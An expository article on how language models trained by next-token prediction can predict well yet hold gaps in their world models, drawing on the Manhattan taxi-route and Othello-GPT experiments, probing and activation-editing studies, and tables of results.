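# Gaps in the world models that language models learn from next-token prediction

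## What a world model is, and how good prediction can hide its gaps

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and returns a probability for each possible next piece. Developers train it on very large collections of text, adjusting its internal numbers (its weights) until it gives high probability to whatever came next. Although developers don't supply a map or a rulebook, the trained models answer questions about geography, play board games and solve physics problems. Many researchers explain this by supposing that the network has learned some internal picture of the things the text is about, which they call a world model.

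Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* traces the idea of a world model to the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that an organism carries a "small-scale model" of external reality in its head and uses it to try out alternatives before acting. The term has since gained other meanings. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, calls it "surprisingly ambiguous" because people apply it to learned simulators, video generators and predictors of physical systems.

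A language model's world model, in the fairly modest sense needed here, is what it has learned about the states of a domain and how they change, in a form it can use to answer questions. A state is everything about the present situation that determines what can happen next, such as the position of the pieces on a board. A world-model gap is a part of the domain's structure that the model has not learned, has learned wrongly, or has learned but cannot reliably use. Such gaps are easy to miss because a model can predict text almost perfectly and still have large ones.

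### Tokens and the next-token loss

The pieces of text are tokens, each usually a word or part of a word. A fixed procedure, the tokeniser, cuts the text into tokens and replaces each one with a number before passing it to the network, so the network does not directly receive the spelling of a word.

*Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) illustrates next-token prediction with an unfinished sentence, "The Earth revolves around the ...", after which a good model gives high probability to "sun" and very little to unrelated words. Training works by reducing a single number, the next-token loss:

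loss = average, over all positions in the text, of −log p(next token | earlier tokens)

Suppose that every word is one token, and that a model gives probability 0.5 to "around", 0.8 to the following "the" and 0.9 to "sun". With natural logarithms, the losses on the three words are 0.69, 0.22 and 0.11, and their average is 0.34. If a second model gives the same probabilities to the first two words but only 0.01 to "sun", its loss on "sun" is 4.61 and its average is 1.84, so a confident mistake on one word can greatly increase the average loss. No model can reach a loss of zero on ordinary text, because nobody can predict such text with certainty. A model achieves the lowest possible loss by giving every continuation its true probability.

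The formula doesn't refer to the Earth or the sun. A network that had memorized a common phrase would get the same 0.11 as one that had learned how the solar system is arranged.

Next-token prediction is only the first stage of training for current models. *Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book on the dangers of AI, notes that early systems such as GPT-2 learned from prediction alone. Developers now add fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples, and reinforcement learning, which strengthens outputs that score well on a task. A reasoning model is a language model given a lot of this further training, mostly reinforcement learning, so that it writes a long chain of thought (intermediate steps) before its answer. Writing these steps can let the model work out things it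 could not produce at once. Knowledge in the weights is what a model retains from training, and knowledge in context is what the user has put in the prompt. A model may handle a fact well in one form and badly in the other.

### States, transitions and two common tests

To check whether a model has recovered a world, researchers need a world simple enough to write down in full. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses deterministic finite automata. Each has a finite set of states, a finite set of tokens, a start state, a set of accepting states, and a deterministic rule, meaning that the current state and the token together determine the next state.

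One example is a door with a lock, which has three states and four tokens and starts closed. A dash marks an illegal move.

| Present state | "open" | "close" | "lock" | "unlock" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | – | Closed | – | – |
| Closed | Open | – | Locked | – |
| Locked | – | – | – | Closed |

In this world, "lock, unlock, open, close" is a legal text, but "lock, open" is not. A model trained on many legal texts without labels for the states would have to infer from the words alone that they describe something like a door. Different histories can also lead to the same state. The door is closed after either "open, close" or "lock, unlock", and exactly the same continuations are legal.

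Two tests are common in this kind of research. The next-token test measures how often a model's top prediction is a legal continuation. The other test uses a probe, a simple classifier or regression that estimates a fact about the state (such as whether a door is locked) from the network's internal activations, the numbers it computes while making a prediction. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model's predictions depend on it.

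### Why prediction might force a model to learn the world

Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, gave a well-known version of the argument in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that predicting the next token well means understanding "the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token". The argument is based on compression. A low next-token loss is equivalent to a short encoding of the text, and *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) also starts from this equivalence. The shortest way to encode many sentences about the world may well be to encode the world and derive the sentences from it. Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement gives the example of a physics professor who thinks in silence and then answers a student's new question. A model that could predict the answer the first time it appeared would have to be able to do the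 physics.

Vafa and colleagues proved that, for finite automata, a model satisfies exact next-token prediction if and only if it recovers the automaton (Proposition 2.3). By their definitions, a model satisfies exact next-token prediction if, after every legal sequence, it gives non-zero probability to every legal next token and to no illegal one. It recovers the automaton if, after every legal sequence, it can generate every legal continuation of any length and no illegal ones.

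One direction of the proof is immediate, because a model that gets continuations of every length right also gets those of length one right, which is exact next-token prediction. In the other direction, a continuation is legal if and only if each of its tokens is legal given the tokens before it. A model with exact next-token prediction will therefore generate every legal continuation in full and assign zero probability to at least one token of any illegal one.

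So the intuition is basically sound, at least for worlds of this type. But the proposition is only about what the model can generate, and leaves open whether anything inside the network resembles a map or a board. It also doesn't take into account how large the probabilities are. Real networks give every token at least a tiny probability, so in practice the researchers count a token as rejected if its probability is below a threshold, 1% in their main experiments. Most importantly, the condition covers every legal sequence, including the many that no training set contains. No real model meets that standard, so the practical question is what follows when a model comes close.

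### Almost always right does not mean almost recovered

Good next-token prediction is weak evidence of an accurate world model, as Vafa and colleagues show with a game they call cumulative Connect-4. Two players take turns dropping discs into a grid with 7 columns and a large number of rows, say 1,000. Players can choose any column that isn't full. Four in a row has no effect, and play continues until the grid is full. Each move is a token from 1 to 7, and the state is the number of discs in each column.

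Now take a "model" that ignores the game entirely and gives each of the seven columns a probability of 1/7 at every turn. Each column can hold anything from 0 to 1,000 discs, which makes 1,001 possible heights, and 1,000 of them leave room for another disc. The share of states in which no column is full is therefore

(1000/1001)⁷ ≈ 0.993

So in more than 99% of states, any column this model outputs is a legal move. It would score nearly perfectly on the next-token test even though it treats roughly 10²¹ different states as the same state.

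The training loss would hardly reveal it either. If the players choose at random among the open columns, each move has probability 1/7 while all seven are open, which matches the model's prediction. When one column is full, each of the others has probability 1/6, and the model's prediction of 1/7 raises the loss on that move by log(7/6), or about 0.15. Averaged over all states, the increase is roughly 0.001 on a loss of about 1.95. Under these assumptions, learning to count discs would reduce the loss by less than a tenth of one per cent.

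This happens because the states differ only in their distant consequences. With the door, each state permits a different set of next tokens, so one step is enough to tell them apart. In general, one step is not enough. John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved that for any two distinct states of a minimal automaton (one with no redundant states), some sequence is legal from one and illegal from the other, but their theorem doesn't guarantee that the sequence is short. Vafa and colleagues describe two Connect-4 boards with the same legal next moves. The shortest sequence that separates them is four moves long, but some others separate them only at the thirtieth move.

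The researchers therefore test longer continuations in two ways. Their sequence compression test checks whether the model allows the same continuations after two histories that lead to the same state. Their sequence distinction test uses histories that lead to different states and checks whether the model identifies the continuations that are valid after only one of them. Both tests are necessary because the uniform guesser passes the compression test by treating all histories alike, but finds none of the distinguishing continuations in the distinction test. Probes can't replace these tests. In the Manhattan taxi experiment, probes read the current intersection correctly more than 90% of the time from models that did badly on at least one of the tests.

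The next-token test misses other problems too. It scores only the top prediction, and *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that a model can reach 100% accuracy on that measure while misrepresenting the true distribution. If two continuations occur 60% and 40% of the time, a model that gives them probabilities of 99% and 1% still ranks the more common one first. Small errors also accumulate over a long sequence, a problem that *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) raises in its survey of models that predict the next state of a text environment. If a model is right 99% of the time at each step and its errors are independent, it gets through 100 steps without a mistake only about 37% of the time.

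Success over many steps is much stronger evidence of a world model. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves, for fully observed environments, that any agent able to reach a sufficiently wide range of multi-step goals must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) restates the result in terms of how accurately an observer can reconstruct the environment from the agent's choices. The error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the depth of the goals the agent can achieve. A bound of this form guarantees little at a depth of one, which is roughly the depth that next-token prediction tests.

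### The dispute over text and world models

Researchers disagree about how much language models can learn from next-token prediction, but some people think it does produce world models. The blogger Scott Alexander argued that prediction shapes a network but need not describe what happens inside it, much as evolution shaped human brains that do arithmetic without thinking about reproduction (*Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, Astral Codex Ten, February 2026). The Berkeley computer scientist Angjoo Kanazawa said that a language model "already has a very good world model", though one that researchers do not understand (*The next AI revolution could start with world models*, Scientific American, January 2026).

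Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, rejected this in Patel's September 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*. He thinks a language model can predict what a person would say, which is different from predicting what will happen. Yann LeCun, who left Meta to found a company that builds world models by other means, said in an April 2026 lecture that today's systems are "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world", according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026).

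This disagreement is partly about definitions. LeCun defines a world model as a system that predicts the next state of the world from the present state and an imagined action, which is more demanding than Kanazawa's definition. It is also partly about which worlds are meant. When Patel objected that language models had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, Sutton replied that mathematics is more like computation, whereas the empirical world has to be learned from its consequences. Overall prediction scores do little to settle the disagreement, so the question has to be answered domain by domain. Cumulative Connect-4 shows that a low loss does not imply a world model, though prediction can yield one, at least for finite automata, by Proposition 2.3.

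### Kinds of gap and their suspected causes

Cumulative Connect-4 can also illustrate the different kinds of gap. The uniform guesser has not learned the state, since it keeps no record of the discs. A second model might count the discs accurately but have learned a wrong rule, such as treating a column as full at 900 discs. A third might have learned the state but be unable to use it reliably, so that a probe reads every column's height correctly from the activations while the model still proposes moves in full columns. All three would do well on the next-token test, but they are likely to need different remedies. More examples may fix a missing rule, while a model that already holds the information may need only a different prompt or room for a chain of thought.

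As for causes, researchers suspect the training objective, the tokeniser and the data.

The argument against next-token prediction as an objective is that the loss scores one token at a time, with the correct earlier tokens always supplied (teacher forcing), so treating two different states as the same barely raises the loss if they differ only in the long run. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) tries to fix this by also training the network to predict its next internal state from the current one and the incoming token. This should push the network towards internal states that it can update consistently from one token to the next.

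The tokeniser can remove structure before training begins. Most tokenisers use byte-pair encoding or a similar method, which merges frequent sequences of characters into single tokens. The network then doesn't receive the letters or digits within a token separately, even when a question is about them.

The training data may fit more than one set of rules. Suppose Connect-4 were played on a board with 1,000 rows, and every recorded game stopped after 500 moves. No column could have filled up, so the rule "you can always play in any column" would fit the records as well as the true rule, which excludes full columns. The rule a network learns would depend on its inductive bias, the kind of rule a learner tends to favor when the data allow several. The two rules would differ only on positions with a full column, which are out of distribution, meaning unlike the training examples.

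Some evidence suggests that the training data matter a good deal. Vafa and colleagues found that models trained on random or synthetic sequences recovered more structure than models trained on more realistic ones, although all were trained on next-token prediction. In the taxi experiment, however, the random set was also by far the largest, with 91 million sequences against 2.9 million for the shortest routes, so the amount of data may explain some of the difference.

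## Taxi routes in Manhattan: valid directions and a disputed map

A street map suits this kind of test because errors in a copy are easy to see. Vafa and colleagues took records of New York taxi rides from early 2014, kept those within Manhattan, and matched each pickup and drop-off to the nearest intersection. Their map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each street is labeled with one of eight compass directions (N, NE, E and so on), and no intersection has two outgoing streets with the same label.

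Each ride is a sequence of tokens, with one for the origin, one for the destination, one for each turn and a stop token. The sequence omits the intersections along the way. The legal next tokens depend on both the taxi's current intersection and its destination, because the stop token is legal only at the destination. Each state therefore combines a current intersection with a destination, which gives 4,580², or about 21 million, states.

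The researchers built three training sets on this map:

- Shortest paths: the shortest route by distance for each recorded ride, 2.9 million sequences in all.
- Noisy shortest paths: the shortest routes again, but after adding random traffic delays to the streets in 50 different patterns, which gave 31 million sequences.
- Random walks: 91 million sequences that start at a random intersection and take random legal turns, with a length between 3 and 100.

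They trained transformers of two sizes from scratch on each set and analyzed the size that predicted new routes better. This was the 89.3-million-parameter model for shortest paths and the 1.5-billion-parameter model for the other two sets.

For pairs of origin and destination that were not in the training data, the three models produced valid routes 96% to 99% of the time, and the shortest-path model found the shortest possible route 97% of the time. The models' top prediction was a legal turn almost 100% of the time.

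### Two routes to the same corner

The sequence compression and sequence distinction tests both use the Myhill-Nerode boundary. For two states, q₁ and q₂, this is the set of shortest continuations that distinguish them, meaning those that are legal from q₁ but not from q₂ and whose shorter beginnings are all legal from both.

A model has a boundary too. Let s₁ and s₂ be two histories, one leading to each state. The model accepts a continuation after a history if every token in it clears the 1% threshold. Its boundary is then the set of continuations that it accepts after s₁ but not after s₂, and of which it accepts every shorter beginning after both. Two numbers compare this with the truth:

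precision = share of the model's boundary that is in fact legal from q₁ and illegal from q₂

recall = share of the true boundary that the model accepts after s₁ and rejects after s₂

Suppose a taxi bound for some destination can reach corner C by driving "E, N" or "N, E". The state is the same either way, so the true boundary is empty. Suppose the model correctly gives both north and east a good probability at C after either route. But one block further north, it gives a turn east a probability of 30% if the taxi reached C by "E, N" and only 0.4% if it came by "N, E". The continuation "N, E" from C is then in the model's boundary, although it should be equally legal after both routes. Any such continuation is an error in the compression test, so this pair of routes scores 0. It would score 1 only if the model's boundary were empty.

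Checking only the next turn would have missed this. The random-walk model scored 100% on compression when the researchers compared only the next turn, but 50% when they compared complete continuations.

To illustrate distinction, take a second corner, F, which also has streets north and east. If the street north of F leads to a corner with no way east, then "N, E" is legal from C but illegal from F, so it belongs to the true boundary between them. A model that treats C and F as the same place will miss this difference.

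| Training data | Legal next turn | Probe reads intersection | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The random-walk model's compression score of 0.50 partly reflects how strict the test is. For each pair of routes, the researchers sampled 30 continuations after one route and checked them after the other. The pair failed if any token's probability fell below 1%. If each continuation had an independent 2.3% chance of a mismatch, about half of all pairs would fail, since 0.977³⁰ ≈ 0.50. When the researchers lowered the threshold to 0.01%, the compression score rose to 0.79 while distinction recall stayed at 0.97. At a threshold of one in a million, compression reached 0.99,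 but recall fell to 0.11 because almost every continuation then passed.

The two models trained on shortest paths did badly at every threshold. Some of their failures may reflect unfamiliar input, since the histories in both tests came from random walks, which look nothing like efficient routes. But a model with a usable map should be able to work out where the taxi is even after an inefficient route.

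### The reconstructed map and the detours

Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map that each model's routes imply. They sampled 6,400 origin-destination pairs, generated a route for each, and traced the routes over the true map. Whenever a route took a street that did not exist, their algorithm added one, choosing the end point that made the most later turns possible. It could not add a street longer than half a mile or give any intersection more than four streets.

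The map from the random-walk model contains streets labeled with the wrong direction and streets that would have to pass over neighboring ones. Even with these additions, the algorithm could not fit 1,987 of the 6,400 routes. As a control, the researchers took correct routes and relabeled a random street in 20% of them, matching the model's share of invalid routes. The map from these routes was much closer to the real Manhattan. They concluded that the model's errors were not just transcription errors, and that transformers of this kind are "very far from recovering the true street map of New York City".

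The researchers used detours to test whether any of this matters for navigation. At each turn, with a fixed probability, they replaced the model's choice with a random legal turn from which the destination could still be reached. With no detours, 99% of the shortest-path model's routes were valid. That fell to 69% when each turn had a 1% chance of being a detour, and to 8% when the chance was 10%.

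With a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, the share of valid routes fell by 30 percentage points. A route in the shortest-path data has about 38 turns, so the chance of meeting at least one detour is 1 − 0.99³⁸, or about 32%. A single forced turn therefore appears to have been enough to make nearly every affected route invalid.

The random-walk model was far more robust to detours. It produced valid routes 97% of the time when half of all turns were random detours, and 74% of the time when three quarters were. When each detour was instead the legal turn that the model ranked lowest, the rates fell to 93% and 51%.

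Public accounts made the experiment sound broader than it was. MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding* (2024) presented the result as a finding about "a popular type of generative AI model". Live Science's *Large language models not fit for real world use, scientists warn* named GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, then described the driving directions. Those directions came from small networks trained only on taxi routes. GPT-4 was tested only on seating puzzles, in a separate experiment.

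### A map inside the random-walk model

A route can go wrong because the model's map is wrong, or because the model has lost track of its position on an accurate map. It is hard to tell which from the routes, so Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas looked inside the network in *World Modeling in Transformers* (September 2026). They concentrate on the 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on random walks.

For each intersection, they averaged the network's activations over many visits and subtracted the average over all intersections. The difference is a direction in the space of activations that represents that intersection. To read the taxi's position on a new ride, they picked the intersection whose average was closest to the current activations. At layer 18 of 48, this method was right 99.7% of the time, and for 99.6% of the intersections it was right on at least 90% of visits.

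To test whether the model uses the encoded position, they also edited it. They chose rides in which the taxi had reached an intersection, X, one turn from its goal, and picked another intersection, T, that was also one turn from the goal but in a different direction. At layer 11, they subtracted the activation direction for X and added the one for T. In 93% of 200 scenes, the model then chose the turn that would lead from T to the goal. It never did so without the edit, and did so 8% of the time when they added the activation directions for random intersections instead. In a larger set of scenes covering 4,202 intersections, the edit worked more than half the time for 94% of the intersections. This is strong evidence that the model's turns depend on the encoded position.

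The directions also contain information about the streets. From an intersection's average activations, the researchers recovered its exact set of legal turns in 99.4% of cases. Legal turns don't show where each street leads, so the researchers also trained probes to predict the next intersection after each turn. The probes were right 89.2% of the time on intersections held out of training. This is a much better map than the reconstruction suggests, although about one connection in ten was still wrong or unreadable by this method.

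To choose among the legal streets, the model uses what Beckmann and colleagues call a goal compass, a circular pattern in the activations that encodes the direction from the current intersection to the destination. They found it by sorting rides into 16 groups by the bearing of the goal and comparing the average activations. The decoded bearing had a median error of 18 degrees. When they set the compass to a bearing they chose, the taxi drove roughly that way for the next 12 turns. When they removed it, more than 99% of turns were still legal, but the share of rides that reached goals 18 to 32 turns away fell from 94% to 23%. So the model has separate mechanisms for finding legal turns and for choosing among them, and a test of legal turns measures only the first.

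### Crowded directions and illegal turns

If the map is this good, the illegal turns need another explanation. Beckmann and colleagues attribute them to superposition, in which a model represents more features than its space has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. A space can hold only as many mutually perpendicular directions as it has dimensions. The model has directions for 4,516 intersections, and 244 dimensions account for 90% of the variation among them. Each intersection's direction is on average 48 degrees from its nearest neighbor.

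The cost of this is interference. The cosine of 48 degrees is about 0.67, so a signal for the true intersection also registers, at about two thirds of its strength, on the closest wrong one. In the researchers' units, the signal had a typical strength of a little over 400 in a sample of states where they could read the position correctly, and the background noise was around 50. With a signal of 450, the nearest wrong intersection registers about 300, and the true one leads by 150. If the signal drops to 170, the wrong intersection registers 114, and the lead is only 56. Ordinary noise can then put the wrong intersection in front, and the model favors turns that are legal there. (This example is a simplification, because there are thousands of other directions, most of them less closely aligned.)

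This often does no harm. Intersections with the same set of legal turns tend to have similar directions, which the researchers call affordance packing (an affordance is an action that a situation permits). They grouped the intersections by legal turns into 104 groups and found that 91% had a direction closer to their own group's average than to any other group's. So if the model mistakes an intersection for a similar one, it will usually still choose a legal turn. It also uses the positions it computed over the last several turns, so it may soon recover the correct position.

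Next-token prediction could easily lead to such an arrangement, since places with the same legal turns often don't need separate predictions. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) studies a simple case, using small transformers trained on walks across a lattice. With a few obstacles in place, three squares allow only steps up or down, with the same probabilities, even though the walks that follow differ. Activations just after the attention stage encoded position and time, while those near the output were closer to the next-step probabilities alone.

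The order in which a network learns the city is also consistent with this. Beckmann and colleagues trained a smaller network on random walks for 300,000 updates. After 3,000 updates, they could read the exact set of legal turns from its activations for 98% of intersections, but could reliably identify only 22% of the intersections. By the end of training, they could identify more than 99%. The network apparently learned which turns were legal at the taxi's location before it learned which intersection the taxi was at.

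The position signal is much weaker when the taxi is late in a ride and still far from its goal, and noise also grows with the length of the ride. The 6,400 pairs used to reconstruct the map were a median of 32 turns apart, compared with 9 in the training data. The model had learned to imitate random walks, so it wandered and was often still far from its goal late in a ride. States in which the taxi has made at least 60 turns and has at least 20 to go make up 0.1% of states in ordinary rides. In a new set of rides over the longer distances, they made up 5.4% of states and produced 57% of the illegal turns.

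The illegal turns fell into several types. In about a quarter of them, a wrong intersection similar to the true one had the strongest signal. In another quarter, the true intersection still had the strongest signal, but others were active enough to allow an illegal turn. In 29%, the position code had largely broken down, and the intersection with the strongest signal had little to do with the true one. Most of the rest came late in long rides, when a signal to stop driving was also active. Removing the noise from the position code eliminated between 63% and 90% of the probability on illegal turns, depending on the type of failure. The researchers could also produce illegal turns in rides without these failures by weakening the position signal and adding noise.

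This account also allows another interpretation of the noise control in the 2024 experiment. Relabeling a random street imitates a typing error. A model that loses track of its location may make a series of turns that fit some other intersection, which could well distort a reconstructed map more than the same number of typing errors.

### What reinforcing the signal repairs

Finally, Beckmann and colleagues added the direction representing the true intersection to the model's layer 11 activations after every turn. In their stress test, which uses long rides like those used for the map, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. Success on the detour test rose from 63.1% to 71.9%, and the compression score from 0.524 to 0.691.

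The first result supports their explanation well, because the help removed about two thirds of the rides with illegal turns. The second gives much weaker support, because the help removed only about a quarter of the failures in their detour test. That test was the hardest version, with a 75% chance at each turn of forcing the legal turn to which the model gave the lowest probability. Some of the remaining failures may have little to do with position. In a detailed run without the help, 25.6% of rides ended in an illegal turn and another 10.7% stopped in the wrong place. A user also couldn't apply the help as a remedy, because the researchers had to know where the taxi was to provide it.

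Their analysis of the compression test is probably more damaging to the 2024 interpretation. They inspected 146 pairs of routes to a shared intersection and found that the activations identified the correct intersection at the end of both routes in every pair, including the 94 pairs that failed the test. They then kept 60 pairs of routes fixed and changed only the destination. The compression score was 0.983 when the destination was fewer than five turns away and 0.167 when it was more than 60 turns away. Since the routes to the intersection were the same each time, the low score seems to measure how often the model makes errors on the long drive afterwards, and cannot mean that the model failed to represent the two routes as leading to the same place.

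The test can also overrate a model. Very early in training, fewer than 2% of the smaller network's rides stayed on real streets, but its compression score was 0.404 because it produced the same nonsense after both histories.

This only partly overturns the original claim. Judged by what it can generate, the random-walk model has still not recovered Manhattan, but its bad routes do not show that its internal map is incoherent. The model represents most of the street structure but cannot always use it. That is still a world-model gap, and it matters to anyone who needs a route across the whole city, but further training on the streets would not be the obvious way to close it.

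### The models trained on shortest paths

This defence applies only to the random-walk model. When Beckmann and colleagues applied the same methods to the other two models from 2024, they found much less of a map.

| Measurement | Shortest paths | Noisy shortest paths | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersections read correctly on at least 90% of visits | 12.7% | 17.1% | 99.6% |
| Next intersection predicted after a legal turn | 23.5% | 12.2% | 89.2% |
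| Exact set of legal turns recovered | 18.1% | 22.3% | 99.4% |
| Error when steering by the goal compass | 25.8° | 23.2° | 18.1° |
| Long rides without an illegal turn | 71.7% | 74.7% | 91.5% |
| Success on the hardest detour test | 0.0% | 0.2% | 63.1% |

The shortest-path model does have a sense of direction, which may explain a good part of its skill. Combined with some knowledge of common turns, this could be enough to guide a taxi through much of a familiar kind of route. But it helps little after a detour if the model can't determine where the taxi is.

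The 12.7% is compatible with the probe score of 0.91 that Vafa and colleagues reported for the same model, because the two numbers measure different things. The 0.91 is an average over positions in test rides, so every correct reading adds to it. The 12.7% is the share of intersections that the method reads correctly on at least 90% of visits. Suppose a taxi visits ten intersections equally often, and the method is right on 85% of visits to nine of them and 95% of visits to the tenth. The average is then 86%, but only one intersection in ten meets the 90% threshold.

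The two studies also used different methods to read position from the activations. Vafa and colleagues trained a linear probe, which can search for any combination of activations that gives the answer, while Beckmann and colleagues compared the activations with plain averages. In a direct comparison on the shortest-path model, a trained probe was right 92.3% of the time and the averages method 53.9%. So the information about position is largely present on ordinary rides, but in a form that the averages method often misses.

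This model does encode information about where the taxi is, but the high probe score is a poor guide to what the model does. Edits to the position made with the probe's directions worked in only 20.5% of scenes, compared with 35.5% for edits made with the averages, even though the probe was far better at reading the position. At intersections left out of the probes' training, probes identified the current position with about 50% accuracy for the shortest-path model and above 99% for the random-walk models. The shortest-path model's code for position therefore does not extend regularly across the city.

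### Why the training routes matter so much

The training routes are a plausible explanation for the difference between the three models, which shared the same training objective. On a random walk, the taxi may leave a corner by any of its streets, so a model can reach the lowest loss only if it has learned which streets exist. On a shortest path, one turn usually has nearly all the probability, so a model can get close to the lowest loss without learning about the other streets. Its training data also contain no examples of a taxi recovering from a wrong turn.

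The other possible explanation for the gap is the amount of data. The model trained on noisy shortest paths had the same 1.5 billion parameters as the random-walk model and went through its data five times, processing about 8.4 billion tokens against the random-walk model's 4.7 billion. Yet its map was hardly better than that of the small shortest-path model. Repeated routes are not as good as new ones, and the random-walk set had about three times as many different sequences, but this result makes it unlikely that the sheer amount of training accounts for the gap.

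A smaller experiment supports the same conclusion. In *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025) trained networks with GPT-2's architecture on four-by-four grids, using a million grids for each type of training. One network learned to continue random walks. Another was given a walk that visited every square once, and learned to give the shortest path between two squares. The names of the squares changed from grid to grid, so neither network could rely on memorizing a single map.

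The random-walk network developed a set of coordinates for the grid by its middle layers. To test whether it relied on them, Baumgartner and colleagues erased its internal record of all earlier directions and asked it to complete a loop. When they did this in the early layers, it failed on all but the simplest loops. When they did it from layer 8 onwards, it succeeded every time, so by then it must have stored its position in some other form. On larger five-by-five grids, 98.3% of its next steps were correct. The shortest-path network depended on the record of earlier directions in every layer. It was perfect on the kind of problem it had trained on, but solved only 3.6% of problems that required crossing a five-by-five grid from edge to edge.

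After further training with random walks as its input, the shortest-path network did better on new grids but still depended on the directions. The comparison is imperfect because the networks had different tasks as well as different routes, but it suggests that a network may keep a method it learned early even after the data no longer favor it. The random-walk network's last layers also grouped squares by their available moves, much as the Manhattan model groups intersections, so this arrangement is probably not specific to one city or one training run.

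Besides better data, longer training and an added training objective may also help. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* reports that performance on the random-walk routes was still improving after the single pass that the 2024 model received. After six passes, a smaller network trained only on next tokens produced valid routes 85% of the time when three quarters of its turns were random detours, compared with 74% for the original. Adding next-latent prediction raised this to 95%. The choice of routes still seems to matter more, and Beckmann and colleagues consider the training data the most important thing to change. They suggest including more long rides that are still far from their goal. This would also test their explanation of the illegal turns, which is that the position signal fades because such rides are rare in training. If they are right, the signal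 should grow stronger once such rides are common.

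## Othello and chess: enough of the board to find a legal move

The best-known evidence that next-token prediction can produce a world model comes from the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board that starts with four discs in the center. A move is legal only if it traps one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the player's color. The trapped discs then change color. One move can therefore change discs several squares away, and a list of moves doesn't show the resulting colors.

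Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer called Othello-GPT on lists of Othello moves. Each of the 60 squares that start empty had its own token, and the network received no information about the rules or the layout of the board. One version learned from about 112,000 championship games, and another from 20 million synthetic games made of random legal moves. On new games, the top prediction was illegal 5.17% of the time for the championship model and 0.01% for the synthetic model, compared with 93.29% before training.

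Memorization can't explain this. Black has four possible opening moves. When Li and colleagues removed every game that began with a particular one of the four and retrained the network, its error rate rose only to 0.02%.

### Reading and editing the board

Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes, which use only a weighted sum of the activations, were wrong on more than 20% of squares. Probes with a hidden layer of their own, applied to the best layer of each model, were wrong on only 1.7% of squares for the synthetic model (about one per board) and 9.4% for the championship model (about six per board).

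The linear probes were trained to predict each disc's color, but Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the synthetic model encodes whether a disc belongs to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). A disc is black if it is "mine" and Black is to move, or if it is "yours" and White is to move. No weighted sum of whose disc it is and whose turn it is gives the right color in all four cases, so a linear probe can't recover the color from those two facts. Training linear probes on "mine", "yours" and "empty" instead raised the best accuracy from 75.0% to 99.6%.

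To test whether the network uses this board, Li and colleagues edited it. They adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe gave a different color for one disc, and repeated this in each later layer. They then compared the edited board's N legal moves with the network's top N predictions, counting both illegal moves included and legal moves missed as errors. The network averaged 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it. On boards that no legal game could produce, errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The second result is particularly good evidence that the network uses the board, because the network can't have seen those positions in training.

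Nanda and colleagues got a similar result by simply adding the direction for "mine" or "yours" to the activations, which left an average of 0.10 errors. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy, so the original finding is unlikely to depend on one small network.

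### Championship games and random games

The synthetic model also does well on tests of longer continuations. In the same paper as the taxi experiment, Vafa and colleagues applied the compression, distinction and detour tests to both of Li's models.

| Measurement | Championship model | Synthetic model |
|---|---|---|
| Compression precision | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| Distinction precision | 0.65 | 0.99 |
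| Distinction recall | 0.27 | 1.00 |
| Fully legal games, no detours | 100% | 100% |
| Fully legal games, 1% chance of a detour per move | 66% | 99% |
| Fully legal games, 10% chance | 5% | 97% |
| Fully legal games, 50% chance | 1% | 99% |

If each move has a 1% chance of being a detour, a 60-move game has about a 45% chance of containing at least one. The championship model made an illegal move in 34% of its games, so it must have done so in roughly three quarters of the games with a detour. It can continue a game made up of its own moves, but it usually fails after a detour.

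Its compression score of zero is weaker evidence of a flawed world model than it looks. Two championship games can reach the same board by different orders of moves, and the order may help predict what those players will do next. A good predictor of human moves could therefore reasonably give the same next move different probabilities in the two games, and the test would count that as a failure if one probability was above the 1% threshold and the other below it. The detour results don't have this problem, because they measure whether moves are legal, which doesn't depend on who is playing.

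As with the taxi routes, both the amount and the type of data may explain the difference between the models. The synthetic set had about 180 times as many games, and strong players avoid many legal moves that random players try.

### A board worked out from local rules

In 2024, another group of researchers looked inside the synthetic model to see how it works out the colors. They concluded that it probably relies on many narrow rules, a "bag of heuristics", rather than a general procedure for flipping discs.

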